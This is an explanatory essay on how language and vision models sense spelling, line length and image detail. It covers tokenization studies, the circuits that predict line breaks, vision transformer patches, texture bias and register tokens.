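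Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025), in *The Strawberry Problem*, explain why this is hard to learn. They use mutual information (average PMI) to measure how much the text around a word reveals about its spelling. They argue that it is close to zero in ordinary writing, because people rarely mention letters that any reader can see. This can't be literally true, because context helps to predict the next word and, if each word has one spelling, it helps to predict the spelling too. The argument works better as a claim that ordinary writing contains little evidence linking a token's number to its letters. Sentences about strawberries show where the token occurs, but few of them list its letters.

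### Where knowledge of spelling comes from

Some of the evidence comes from the tokenizer. In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) trained small models on altered versions of a web corpus, then trained probes to tell from a token's embedding whether the token contained a given letter. With normal text, their main model reached 66.7 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

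In one version of the corpus, every letter was replaced at random each time it occurred, so no word had a stable spelling. The probe still scored 58.2 percent, but with whole words as tokens its score fell to 50 percent. The difference comes from the merge rules. The tokenizer always joins some pairs of letters, so certain tokens rarely or never follow one another, as with "e" and "s" in the small corpus. These gaps give information about the letters at the edges of tokens.

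English spelling gives further clues, such as "tch" usually following a short vowel, as in "catch". Sato and Sasano cut words into three-letter pieces, which removed any effect of merge rules. The probe did no better than chance on pieces at the start of a word, but it reached 80.3 percent on later pieces, because the preceding letters limit what those pieces can contain.

Meaning and grammar also help a little. Words such as "slip", "slide" and "slope" share both letters and a meaning, and "-ed" and "-ly" mark grammatical roles. When the probe could not rely on other words with the same pair of letters, its accuracy fell by three to four points, and removing word endings from the corpus had an effect of similar size. These results are from small models and English text. The corpus may also have contained word lists and spelling rules, from which a model would learn letters more directly.

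Cosma and colleagues removed all such clues. They invented vocabularies of 256 to 32,768 words, each word a random string of four, six or eight letters, and trained small models on 19 tasks. Seven tasks required working only with whole words, such as reversing the order of words in a sentence. The other twelve required working with letters, such as deleting every r, which turns "Strawberries are red" into "Stawbeies ae ed". The models learned the letter tasks late and suddenly, and larger vocabularies delayed this further. The researchers compare this to percolation, in which separate links accumulate until they abruptly join into one connected network.

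An answer counted only if every character was correct, which can make steady progress look sudden. Cosma and colleagues reply that in earlier work, less strict measures had their turning points at the same stage of training. Sato and Sasano, however, found letter information early, with their probe making about two-thirds of its eventual gain over chance by the first of five checkpoints. The two results are compatible because ordinary English contains clues that random strings lack, and a probe can detect partial information long before a model can carry out a task that depends on it.

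### Spelling inside a trained model

Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, tested how well four trained models with about seven billion parameters each could spell. They showed each model three examples, such as "orange" written as "o r a n g e", and asked it to spell single tokens of at least five letters. Llama 3 spelled 94 percent correctly, but Amber, which has a much smaller vocabulary, spelled only 59 percent correctly.

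The embeddings held only part of the spelling. In three of the four models, a probe could identify the first letter from the embedding more than 80 percent of the time, but it did worse on each later letter. In the layers above, accuracy rose, dipped, and then climbed sharply at what Hiraoka and Inui call the breakthrough layer, which is just under halfway up in Llama 3. They conclude that the model reconstructs most of the spelling as it works. The high accuracy near the top is less surprising, because the model is about to write the letter the probe is trained to identify.

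Language models seem to combine stored and reconstructed information when they count letters. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probed 16 models for the number of times a letter occurs in a word. Its first test failed because long words tend to have high counts, so a probe could score well using length alone. With words chosen to remove that shortcut, 14 of the 16 models carried more information about the count than simpler facts about the word could explain. About half of this extra information was present even without a question about letters in the prompt.

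A model can have information about a word's letters and still use it poorly. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families counted letters about as accurately as random guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered "1", whatever the word.

### How far tokens explain the mistakes

If tokens cause spelling mistakes, a model's mistakes should depend on how the tokenizer splits each word. *CHARBENCH* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested this on seven models, including GPT-4o, with more than 10,000 English words. The models counted a given letter correctly 77 percent of the time on average, but found the position of its last occurrence only 32 percent of the time.

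How a word was split into tokens hardly mattered for counting. The average correlation between a correct answer and the number of tokens in the word was −0.05, compared with −0.21 for the word's length and −0.31 for the true count. For finding a letter's position, the length of the token containing the letter mattered more. It was the strongest predictor of a correct answer in GPT-4o, the best of the models, but its correlations of about −0.25 account for only about 6 percent of the variation in correctness.

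These weak correlations do not rule out tokens as a cause of the errors, because the study compares different ways of splitting words into tokens with each other, not with a model that receives letters. For a more direct comparison, Rabe and colleagues trained two models on the same data in the same order, but in one they added information about each token's letters to its embedding. With about 800 million parameters, this model counted letters correctly 27.4 percent of the time, compared with 12.6 percent for the other. It also predicted ordinary text slightly better, but neither model could spell a single word backwards.

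Some of these mistakes happen because tokens hide the letters, and the rest come from what the model does with the letters. A video from September 2026 shows the second kind of mistake. ChatGPT's voice mode correctly spelled out "seventeen" and then wrongly insisted that it contained three e's. As Landymore (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User*, an OpenAI employee explained that the voice mode was running an older model and had not passed the question to a stronger one.

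### Writing the letters out

Models that reason step by step can avoid much of the problem by writing a word out letter by letter before they answer. Each letter then becomes a token of its own in the model's input. Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *SubTokenTest*, tested this on practical tasks that depend on single characters. A selection of their results, as percentages of correct answers (for tables, of correct alignment), compares GPT-4, which answers directly, with GPT-5, which reasons first:

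| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct a text from a log of keystrokes | 0 | 100 |
| Hide digits of phone and card numbers | 59 | 98 |
| Judge diagonal lines on a board of the game Gomoku | 34 | 94 |
| Encode and decode ciphers | 25 | 40 |
| Line up the columns of a table | 21 | 36 |

GPT-5's cipher answers were nearly right, with an average similarity of 0.96 to the correct text. But it had to write a lot to succeed, using more than 11,000 tokens on a typical Gomoku problem, about 25 times as many as GPT-4.

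GPT-5 is also a better model in other ways, so a fairer test of reasoning is to vary how much a single model does. When Hou and colleagues raised the reasoning setting of OpenAI's o4-mini from low to high, its score on diagonal Gomoku lines rose from 42 to 97 percent. But more reasoning does not always help. A model with seven billion parameters improved at rewriting DNA and protein sequences until it had written about 2,000 tokens, and then got worse. This result comes from one small model on one task, so it is weak evidence about larger models.

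Letter counting is therefore no longer a general weakness of language models. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), even gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model, made no errors among its valid answers when counting characters in random strings, and its average error on English text was 0.07. Products that answer quickly still make mistakes. In April 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could now count the r's in "strawberry", but users soon found that it failed on "cranberry", according to TechRadar (2026). *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) reported in June that Google's search summaries still wrongly counted p's in "Google".

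A model spelling out a word resembles an animal acting in order to perceive, such as a tick waving its forelegs to catch more odour. But the waving brings in new information from outside, whereas the letters a model writes come from what it has already learned. If it has learned a token's spelling wrongly, writing the letters out will repeat the mistake. A tool that splits text into characters would correct it, because the tool takes the letters from the text itself.

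### Other languages and numbers

Byte-pair encoding merges whatever is frequent in the corpus, so it treats languages unequally. The four merges above reduce "lowest" to two tokens but leave "tower" as five, although the corpus contains all its letters. Words in a language with little text in the corpus likewise break into more and shorter pieces, so the same message takes up more of the context window and requires more computation. Shorter tokens may make letters easier to locate, as they did in English, but Uzan and Pinter did not test other languages.

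Tokens also cause difficulty in languages whose words change form a lot, because the forms of one word can use many different tokens. Rabe and colleagues found that the forms of the German word *hoch* ("high"), such as *hohe*, *höher* and *höchsten*, use 19 different tokens, even without capitals or compounds. Splitting words was meant to help with German, though. Of 100 rare words that Sennrich and colleagues examined in German text, 56 were compounds, which a program can often translate piece by piece. This works best when the splits fall between meaningful parts, but the method splits words based only on frequency.

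Tokenization can also obscure the digits in numbers. A tokenizer that cuts numbers into groups of three digits from the left splits 1234 into "123" and "4" but leaves 567 whole, so to add them a model has to combine the token "4" with the 7 inside "567". Cutting from the right gives "1" and "234", which lines up with "567". A model can tell 567 from 568 because they are different tokens, but, as with letters, it has to learn which digits each token contains. Hou and colleagues cite earlier findings that tokens of several digits make arithmetic less accurate. Their explanation, that the model cannot distinguish the individual digits, is therefore too strong.

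### Models that read bytes

A model can also read bytes instead of such tokens. Bytes are the numbers from 0 to 255 that computers use to store text. Each unaccented English letter is one byte, so a byte-level model receives "lowest" as six numbers and doesn't have to learn which letters the word contains.

The drawback is that the model has to process several times as many units for the same text. Rabe and colleagues write that models without tokenization can match or exceed ordinary ones given the same data, but need much more computation. Cosma and colleagues, however, write that such models learn more slowly and need more data. Some newer designs reduce the computation by grouping bytes inside the model, and *Bolmo* (2025) converts an existing token-based model into a byte-level one instead of training one from scratch.

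Developers can also keep tokens but vary how text is split into them. *StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2026) splits tokens at random during training. A model might receive "lowest" once as "low" and "est" and another time as "lo", "w" and "est", which gives it evidence of what the longer pieces contain.

Using bytes instead of tokens doesn't solve every problem. Hou and colleagues note that models without tokens still struggle with tasks about characters, which fits the finding that many mistakes happen after a model has the letters. A byte is also not always a letter. "Hello" takes five bytes, but the Hindi greeting *namaste* takes eighteen in its own script, because each character needs three. A byte-level model also doesn't receive the shapes of letters. A capital O and a zero look almost the same to a person, but the model receives them as the numbers 79 and 48.

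### A limit on perception or on ease?

Different spellings always produce different input, so a model could perceive any letter, but tokens limit how easily it can learn and use the differences. Conversion to plain text sets a stricter limit because it removes the colour of the ink, which the model can then recover only through another observation channel, such as a screenshot.

How easily a model can use information still matters to its functional umwelt. A small model that answers "1" for every word does not have letter counts in its umwelt, even if a probe can find them in its activity, because it does not use them. The evidence also partly supports both sides of the dispute about universality. Larger models learn more spelling from the same kind of input, as the convergence view predicts. Sato and Sasano's probe reached 75.5 percent on GPT-2 and 84.0 percent on the larger GPT-J. But GPT-4o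 had more trouble finding letters inside long tokens, as one would expect if the input format shapes what a model learns.

How well current models perceive single characters depends a lot on how long they reason. o4-mini can read a Gomoku board almost perfectly when it has room to write out the squares, but misjudges most diagonal lines when it does not. Single characters are therefore part of such a model's umwelt in some states and not in others, like the guide wire for the robotic lawnmower.

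## How a language model senses the layout of a page

Someone writing a birthday card can see when a line is nearly full. A language model receives only tokens, with no margin and no character counts. Yet models train on a lot of text with lines of a fixed maximum width, such as source code, old emails and court rulings. To predict this text well, a model has to predict where the lines end. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, predicts these line endings.

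Researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and put in new ones, so that no line exceeded a chosen width between 15 and 150 characters. The width did not appear in the text, but by the third line the model usually predicted the breaks correctly.

In one example, the limit is 50 characters per line, and the last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters and leaves room for 8. The next word is "aluminum", which needs 9 with the space before it, so the line has to break. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which needs only 4 and fits. To decide whether to break the line, the model needs the line's current length, the limit, and the length of a word it hasn't written yet.

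### Counting the characters

Each token's embedding contains information about how long the token is. Attention heads then add these lengths up. An attention head is a part of the model that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, giving some tokens more weight than others.

Each of the important attention heads in the first layer roughly estimates the number of characters in the line so far. For about the first four tokens of a line, one head puts all its attention on the last line break, and its output represents a short line. After that, it spreads its attention over recent tokens, and its output represents a longer line. The estimate is roughly the number of tokens times four, a typical token's length in characters, adjusted if the recent tokens are unusually long or short. Other heads switch at different points, so the sum of the heads' outputs is more precise than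 any single estimate. Five heads in the first layer account for 93 percent of the variation in the character count, and eleven heads in the first two layers account for 97 percent.

The model stores the count in several dimensions rather than as a single growing quantity. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activity at each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 percent of the variance among them. Ten features cover this curve, each responding to a range of counts, and neighboring ranges overlap. At the word "called", two features are active, one for counts of roughly 35 to 55 and one for roughly 45 to 65. The ranges widen as the counts grow, so the model measures long lines less precisely than short ones.

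Probes trained on this early activity were typically off by about five characters, which is too imprecise to tell whether nine characters will fit in a space of eight. The count becomes more accurate in later layers, and the model also has a more precise way to measure the remaining space.

### Finding the edge

At each line break, the model represents the length of the line that just ended. The two earlier lines in the example are 49 and 47 characters long. They show only that the limit is between 49 and 52, since the next word would have brought the first line to 53. Gurnee and colleagues did not establish how the model combines the lengths of several lines into one estimate.

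The line widths lie on their own curve, which is only loosely aligned with the curve of counts in the model's general activity. Even a count and an equal width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Certain attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, rotate one curve against the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, with a similarity close to 1. When the count and the width match like this, the head gives more weight to the last line break. This added weight signals that the edge is near.

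A simplified version puts both quantities on a circle, with 2 degrees for each character. A count of 42 is then at 84 degrees and a width of 50 at 100 degrees. A head that turns every count forward by 16 degrees brings 42 onto 50. It also brings 92 onto 100, so the same head detects that eight characters are left whatever the width. In symbols:

match = cos(2° × (*w* − *c* − *d*))

Here *w* is the width, *c* is the count and *d* is the head's offset, which is 8. At a count of 42 the match is cos 0°, or 1. At a count of 30 it is cos 24°, which is still 0.91. A plain circle therefore separates nearby counts poorly, and the real curve's extra bends make them less alike. A straight line would not work, because the product of count and width keeps growing instead of peaking near the edge.

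The model also needs more than one boundary head, because a single head's output is much the same with 5 characters left as with 17. It uses several with different offsets, and their combined output separates all the distances that matter.

In later layers, the model compares the remaining space with the length of the word it is about to write. One feature responds only when the word is too long, and it makes a line break more likely and the word (for example, "aluminum") less likely. Another responds when the word just fits, and it makes a break less likely. The model represents the two lengths in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, this boundary ranked a place where the line should break above one where it shouldn't 91 percent of the time.

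### Changing the count

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the count by removing the dimensions containing it from an early layer. The model became much worse at predicting line breaks, but its other predictions hardly changed.

They then kept the aluminum example's text the same and replaced the activity for a count of 42 with the average activity for other counts. Altering six dimensions of this activity was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Line length is therefore part of this model's functional umwelt.

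The researchers also used their findings to build what they call visual illusions. In records of code changes, the characters @@ mark a place where it can make sense to restart the count. When the researchers inserted @@ into the aluminum example without changing the line's length, heads that normally attend to the last line break also attended to the @@. The probability of a line break fell substantially from 0.79.

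Gurnee and colleagues tried 180 pairs of characters, most of which had only a moderate effect. The few that strongly disrupted the prediction were mostly pairs common in code, such as >> and }}, and they tended to be the ones that most diverted the counting heads' attention. The illusion also worked when the researchers asked the model directly which of two texts was shorter. In people, the Müller-Lyer illusion makes a line look longer or shorter depending on the arrowheads at its ends. The researchers do not claim that the two illusions have the same cause, but they suggest that both involve applying a usually helpful habit where it doesn't belong.

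### Place cells and boundary cells

Gurnee and colleagues compare the ten counting features to place cells, neurons in the brain's hippocampus. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) explains that each place cell fires when the animal is in one region, and that the pattern of active cells encodes its location. The counting features would correspond to the place cells of a mouse on a straight track. Features that respond to the space left in a line resemble boundary cells, which fire at particular distances from a wall. The widening ranges also have a parallel in animals, which distinguish large numbers less finely than small ones.

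The comparison has limits. A place cell is a single neuron, whereas the ten features are directions that the researchers' software extracted from the model's activity, and they approximate a continuous curve. A mouse can also turn back, while the count in a line only rises until the line ends.

The resemblance to a mouse's brain may also arise simply because any system that has to fit a long range of values into a few dimensions ends up with something similar. Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points in six dimensions, with each point attracted to its neighbours and repelled by the rest. The points settled into a similar rippled curve, although the simulation had no neurons or language. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence that the model has anything else in common with a mouse.

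### Line breaks in other models

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) repeated the test on models that anyone can download, using web pages with lines of up to 150 characters. Gemma-2 models predicted 71 to 78 percent of the line breaks correctly, while GPT-2 models predicted 12 to 20 percent. Size did not explain the difference, since a Pythia model with 410 million parameters reached 64 percent and the largest GPT-2 model, which is several times bigger, reached only 20 percent. Sinii and Balagansky think the training data matters more, which is plausible, but they did not isolate its effect from those of other differences between the model families.

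Most of the models examined closely had a curve similar to Claude 3.5 Haiku's, with some differences. The count was easiest to read in later layers, never in the first two. In the models other than GPT-2, three dimensions captured at least 94 percent of the variance.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, uses the count. Removing the three main dimensions of the count made the model's line breaks much less accurate, while removing three random dimensions had little effect.

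They also trained the model to bring its internal count closer to an ideal spiral, without telling it where the lines should break. Its average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on line breaks. But when they copied the improved spiral into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9, so the training must also have improved something else. The model needs the count to place its line breaks, but an imprecise count was not the main cause of its mistakes.

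### Other things to count

*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) found that a larger Llama model uses the same kind of aligned curves when it has to write a sentence with a given number of words. Three attention heads respond more strongly as the end of the sentence approaches.

The same heads also work when the text doesn't state the length. The researchers gave the model two random strings of equal length, between 30 and 50 characters, followed by a third. They replaced the activity at the closing marks of the first two strings with activity from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. The heads' output also matched the activity expected near an ending in DNA sequences, the cells of plain-text tables and tweets quoted in news articles. The evidence for these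 uses is weaker, because the researchers selected the examples by hand and did not intervene on them.

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) tested other ordered quantities in three smaller models, with mixed results. For the column of a table and the nesting depth of brackets, one direction captured most of the variance among the averages. Indentation in code usually needed two or three directions. The size of numbers needed four or five and had no orderly set of features.

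Bassi and Tomar suggest that the simple cases are those where a token itself reveals the quantity. This doesn't fit brackets well, because a bracket doesn't show how many others are open around it. In one model, the averages for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, so the single direction may mostly separate text outside brackets from text inside them.

*Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) found that each ordered concept it tested in a language model had its own subspace, with no general direction for order. This is compatible with Dunefsky and colleagues' result because a model can use the same attention heads to count down to different endings without representing sizes and dates in the same subspace.

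### Is this perception?

Gurnee and colleagues think "perception" is a good word for what the early layers do, because the model works out a property its input doesn't state, certain cues can mislead it, and it uses the result to decide what to write. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues, by contrast, that human perception organises stimuli into meaningful objects and situations, whereas a language model at the same stage has only cut text mechanically into pieces.

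That description fits the tokenizer, but the tokenizer is closer to the eye's conversion of light into nerve signals than to human perception. The organising happens afterwards, in the layers where the model builds its count.

*Text as a source of perceptual signal* argues that text can carry information about the world to a suitable receiver, as light does, but that this doesn't make a language model a perceiver. It is easier to argue that a model perceives line length than that it perceives the world, because the line is part of the model's input. But the model registers the number of characters in the line, not its width on paper. "Illness" and "mammoth" both have seven letters, but "mammoth" is wider in most printed fonts.

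This ability can fairly be called "perception" in the functional sense. Birhane and McGann argued that language models don't perceive, since nothing in them tracks the physical world. Their denial is too broad, because the model in the line-breaking study does track the text, although the study gives no reason to think that it tracks a sheet of paper.

Emmeche would say that none of this shows that a line of 42 characters feels long to anyone, and enactivists would add that the model loses nothing if a line is too long.

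On the view that an Umwelt requires only a loop of sensing and acting, the model has more than a sense of length, because it also acts on what it senses. When it senses the edge approaching as it writes, it starts a new line, and the line break enters its input and restarts the count. The act removes the cue that prompted it, as Uexküll's rule requires, although the whole loop runs through text. If someone pastes that text into a narrower window, the lines will wrap in new places, but nothing in the model's input will show the change.

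## How vision transformers see through patches, compared with human vision

A screenshot of the narrower window would show the new line breaks to a model that accepts images. Most such models contain a vision transformer, a neural network that processes an image as a series of small squares. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, adapting a network designed for text with as few changes as possible.

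### From pixels to patches

Vision transformers are usually trained on images of 224 by 224 pixels, which they divide into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, in 14 rows of 14. An image of *H* by *W* pixels gives *HW* / *P*² patches with sides of *P* pixels. The model multiplies the 768 numbers in each patch by a table of learned weights to get the patch's embedding. In the smallest standard version, the embedding also has 768 numbers, so this step can preserve all the detail. A larger version with patches of 32 by 32 pixels reduces 3,072 numbers to 1,024, so some differences between patches almost disappear.

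A patch's embedding doesn't show where in the image the patch came from. Without that information, the model would give a photograph the same label even if someone shuffled its patches. The model therefore adds a second list of numbers to each embedding, with a different list for each position. Before training, these numbers are arbitrary and don't show that patch 15 lies directly below patch 1, so the model has to learn that images have two dimensions. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that training gives similar numbers to neighbouring positions and to positions in the same row or column.

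The patches then exchange information through attention. For each patch, an attention head computes a query *q* and a key *k*, which are short lists of numbers. It compares the query of one patch with the keys of all the patches and turns the resulting scores into weights:

weight on patch *j* = exp(*s*ⱼ) / Σ exp(*s*), where *s*ⱼ = (*q* · *k*ⱼ) / √*d*

The sum runs over all the patches, and *d* is the length of the query. Suppose a patch showing a bicycle's front wheel has a score of 2 with the back wheel, 1 with the frame and 0 with the road. If these were the only patches, the weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the front-wheel patch would receive information from the other three in those proportions.

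Attention gives every patch some weight, so a patch in one corner can draw on the opposite corner in the first layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far attention heads reach and found that some heads in the lowest layers spread their attention over most of the image, while others attended mostly to nearby patches. The typical distance grew in later layers.

Earlier image classifiers were mostly convolutional neural networks (CNNs), in which each unit of the first layer receives only a small neighbourhood of pixels. The network combines information from distant parts of the image only after several layers. This design builds in the assumption that nearby pixels belong together, which helps when data are scarce. With 9 million training images, a vision transformer did much worse than a CNN that used a similar amount of computation, but with 90 million or more it did better.

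### Larger images

Attention compares every patch with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the number of patches. Treating each of the image's 50,176 pixels separately would give about 2.5 billion pairs, while 196 patches give 38,416. Doubling an image's width and height at the same patch size multiplies the number of pairs by sixteen.

The simplest way to limit the computation is to shrink the image. Suppose a photograph of a street measures 2,240 by 2,240 pixels. Shrinking it to 224 by 224 replaces each block of 100 pixels with one. The buildings, the cars and the colour of the sky are still visible, but letters 20 pixels high on a shop sign become 2 pixels high, too small to read. A model may guess that a sign above a row of loaves says "bakery", but training can't teach it to read the letters, because shrinking removes the detail before the model receives the image.

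Shrinking an image can also help. *SemVink* (2025) used pictures with hidden content, which people can find by stepping back. Vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text, missed the content at full resolution but found it in a smaller copy. *SemVink* attributes the misses to repetitive background detail, which drew most of the models' attention in the larger version.

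In a vision-language model, the vision transformer usually serves as an encoder. Its patch embeddings pass through a small connecting network, and the language model receives the result as image tokens alongside the text. These tokens take up space in the context window, so developers limit their number. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) reports that in May 2024 GPT-4o used 85 tokens for a low-resolution image, and 85 plus 170 for each tile of 512 by 512 pixels in high resolution. An image 1,024 pixels square has four tiles, so it takes 765 tokens. Each of a tile's tokens covers about 1,540 pixels on average, six times as many as a patch of 16 by 16.

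Dosovitskiy and colleagues kept the patch size the same for larger images, so an image 384 pixels square gives 576 patches. They stretched the learned positions to fit the larger grid. Many newer vision-language models accept images at or near their original size, up to a limit, and merge neighbouring patches so that each image uses fewer tokens.

A model with tools can also crop an image and enlarge part of it. Alibaba's Qwen team tested its model Qwen3.5-27B on V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images. The model scored 93.7 percent with a tool for running code, which allows cropping, and 89.0 percent without it.

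### The human eye

People also take in a scene in pieces, because only the fovea, a small area at the centre of the retina, gives sharp vision. It covers about as much of a scene as a thumbnail at arm's length, so someone staring at one word on a page will struggle to read words a few centimetres away. The eyes jump to a new place about three times a second, and a person's detailed knowledge of a scene comes from these separate looks. A vision transformer instead divides its image evenly and uses as many numbers for a patch of sky as for a patch of someone's face.

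An eye movement is part of a functional circle, in which something at the edge of view triggers the movement and the movement changes what the person sees next. A model that receives a single image has no such loop. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suspect that this causes some mistakes, because the encoder processes the image without regard to the question and so can't examine the relevant spot more closely. A model that crops the original image does have a loop, and it gains new information from cropping, unlike a model that spells out a word from memory.

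A person's two eyes are about six centimetres apart and receive slightly different views. If you close one eye and then the other, a nearby finger seems to jump against the wall behind it. The brain uses the differences between the two views to judge distance. A single photograph has only one view, so a model has to judge distance from other cues, such as perspective and the familiar sizes of things. People can also use these cues when they look at photographs or get about with one eye closed.

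A photograph also has no duration. Models that accept video receive a series of still frames, and Qwen3.5 takes two frames per second by default. A wink can happen in the half second between frames. Developers can raise the rate, but every extra frame uses more tokens.

Human vision also guides movement. Someone reaching for a cup sees her hand approach it and corrects the reach on the way. An image classifier produces a label, and the label doesn't change the image. This difference comes from the job developers gave the model, since the same kind of network can help steer a robot or choose where to click on a screenshot.

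When people can't look around, they make some of the same mistakes as models. After a glimpse of a red square and a green circle, a person may report a red circle, and vision-language models mix up colours and shapes in the same way. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) found that models made more errors when their internal representations of different things overlapped more. The paper explains that animals reduce such interference by attending to one object at a time.

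### Texture and shape

The best-known experiment on how people and networks recognize objects predates the vision transformer. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and four CNNs sorted the pictures into 16 categories. People saw each picture for only 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, to make the comparison fairer to the networks.

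The measure, called shape bias, counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People's shape bias was 95.9 percent. The networks scored between 17.2 and 42.9 percent, so they mostly called the elephant-skinned cat an elephant.

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the training task caused the texture bias, because texture is often enough to label an ImageNet photograph correctly. A network that could use only windows of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to contain the outline of most objects, still had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0 percent of ImageNet photographs. The researchers then repainted every photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the label. Trained and tested on these pictures, the restricted network reached only 10.0 percent. Training an ordinary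 CNN, ResNet-50, on the repainted pictures raised its shape bias from 22 to 81 percent. Its architecture had not changed, so the training data must have caused most of the original texture bias.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes the term "texture bias". A conflict between two cues shows which one a network follows, but not how well it would do with only one of them, so this paper suppresses cues separately. Geirhos and colleagues had also tested single cues, and their networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and edge drawings, though the unfamiliar style of these pictures may partly explain this.

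Vision transformers tend to rely on texture less than CNNs do, and the usual explanation is that attention reaches across the whole image. But *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* cites earlier work in which changing the training images, such as by blurring them, affected shape bias more than changing the architecture did. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) supports this. Training networks on images that changed over time in the way a child's vision develops raised shape bias to 0.90, compared with 0.34 for a network with ordinary training and an average of 0.88 for children aged four to six.

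A high shape bias doesn't mean that a network sees as people do. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes small images altered so heavily that people have trouble recognising them, while a CNN still labels them correctly. The alterations destroyed texture sooner than edges. If reliance on texture explained the gap between people and CNNs, a vision transformer should have made better use of the remaining edges than a second CNN. But the transformer kept 8 to 11 percentage points less of its normal accuracy than the second CNN did. The second CNN may have had an advantage because the images were made to suit a CNN, but the result still doesn't support the idea that relying on shape closes the gap.

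### Information stored in the background

By the last layer of a vision transformer, a patch's embedding may contain little information about the patch. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found this in DINOv2, a family of models that Meta trained on images without labels. In the largest version, about 2 percent of the final embeddings were outliers, with roughly ten times the usual magnitude. Most came from uniform areas of background, where a patch looks much like its neighbours.

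Darcet and colleagues trained probes on single embeddings. A probe identified the patch's position in the image 41.7 percent of the time from an ordinary embedding and 22.8 percent of the time from an outlier. Outliers also contained less information about the patch's own pixels, but far more about the image as a whole. On photographs of aircraft, a probe correctly named the type of aircraft 17.1 percent of the time from one ordinary embedding and 79.1 percent of the time from one outlier. The embedding of a patch of empty sky can therefore contain more information about the aeroplane than the embedding of a patch elsewhere in the picture.

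Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model learns which patches add little and reuses their embeddings to store information about the whole image. To test this, they trained models with a few extra embeddings, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image, and the outliers disappeared. On a standard set of photographs, the score of one method that locates objects from patch embeddings rose from 35.3 to 55.4 percent with DINOv2 but fell slightly with another model, OpenCLIP.

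The finding holds for only some designs. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, confirmed it for the largest DINOv2 model. They also found outliers in several smaller models and concluded that size alone does not determine whether outliers appear. Vision transformers that reduce the resolution from stage to stage behaved differently. In one of them, the researchers could recover each outlier's position perfectly from its embedding, and the outliers contained less information about the whole image than ordinary embeddings did.

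The information does not have to go into the background either. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traced the outliers to a small set of neurons and moved the outliers to other parts of the image by activating those neurons there. Some developers now use registers deliberately. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) describes a model that receives several images and exchanges information between them through registers.

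In the human eye, each spot on the retina corresponds to one direction in the visual field. A vision transformer's activity can't always be read as the same kind of map, because an outlier patch can show sky while its embedding mainly records an aeroplane elsewhere in the image. Uexküll warned that an animal's inner representation of its surroundings, which he called the counterworld, need not resemble anything outside, and his warning applies here too.

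### Counting line crossings

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues called vision-language models "blind" because of their results on BlindTest, a set of seven simple tests. In one test, the models had to say whether two bent lines crossed zero, one or two times. Four leading models of 2024 were right 56.84 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Across all seven tests, they averaged 58.07 percent, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 77.84 percent.

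"Blind" was an exaggeration even then, because most of the models did far better with more space between the shapes. Some mistakes also came from familiar images rather than poor vision. All four models usually counted five overlapping circles correctly, but with six or more, three of them were almost always wrong. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted more than five circles, it answered "five" 99.74 percent of the time. The researchers attribute this to the five-ring Olympic logo. Wrong answers of "five" were much less common with overlapping pentagons, which have no such logo.

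Coarse patches don't explain the results well. If they were the main problem, the models should have done better on larger images, where more patches cover each crossing. But accuracy on the crossing lines was similar for images 384, 768 and 1,152 pixels wide. (The companies' software may have shrunk the largest ones.)

Newer models do much better on the same tests. Qwen published these scores, in percent, along with scores on BabyVision, a set of visual puzzles that small children find easy:

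| Model | BlindTest | BabyVision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 75.8 | 20.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.5 | 18.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 79.5 | 22.2 |
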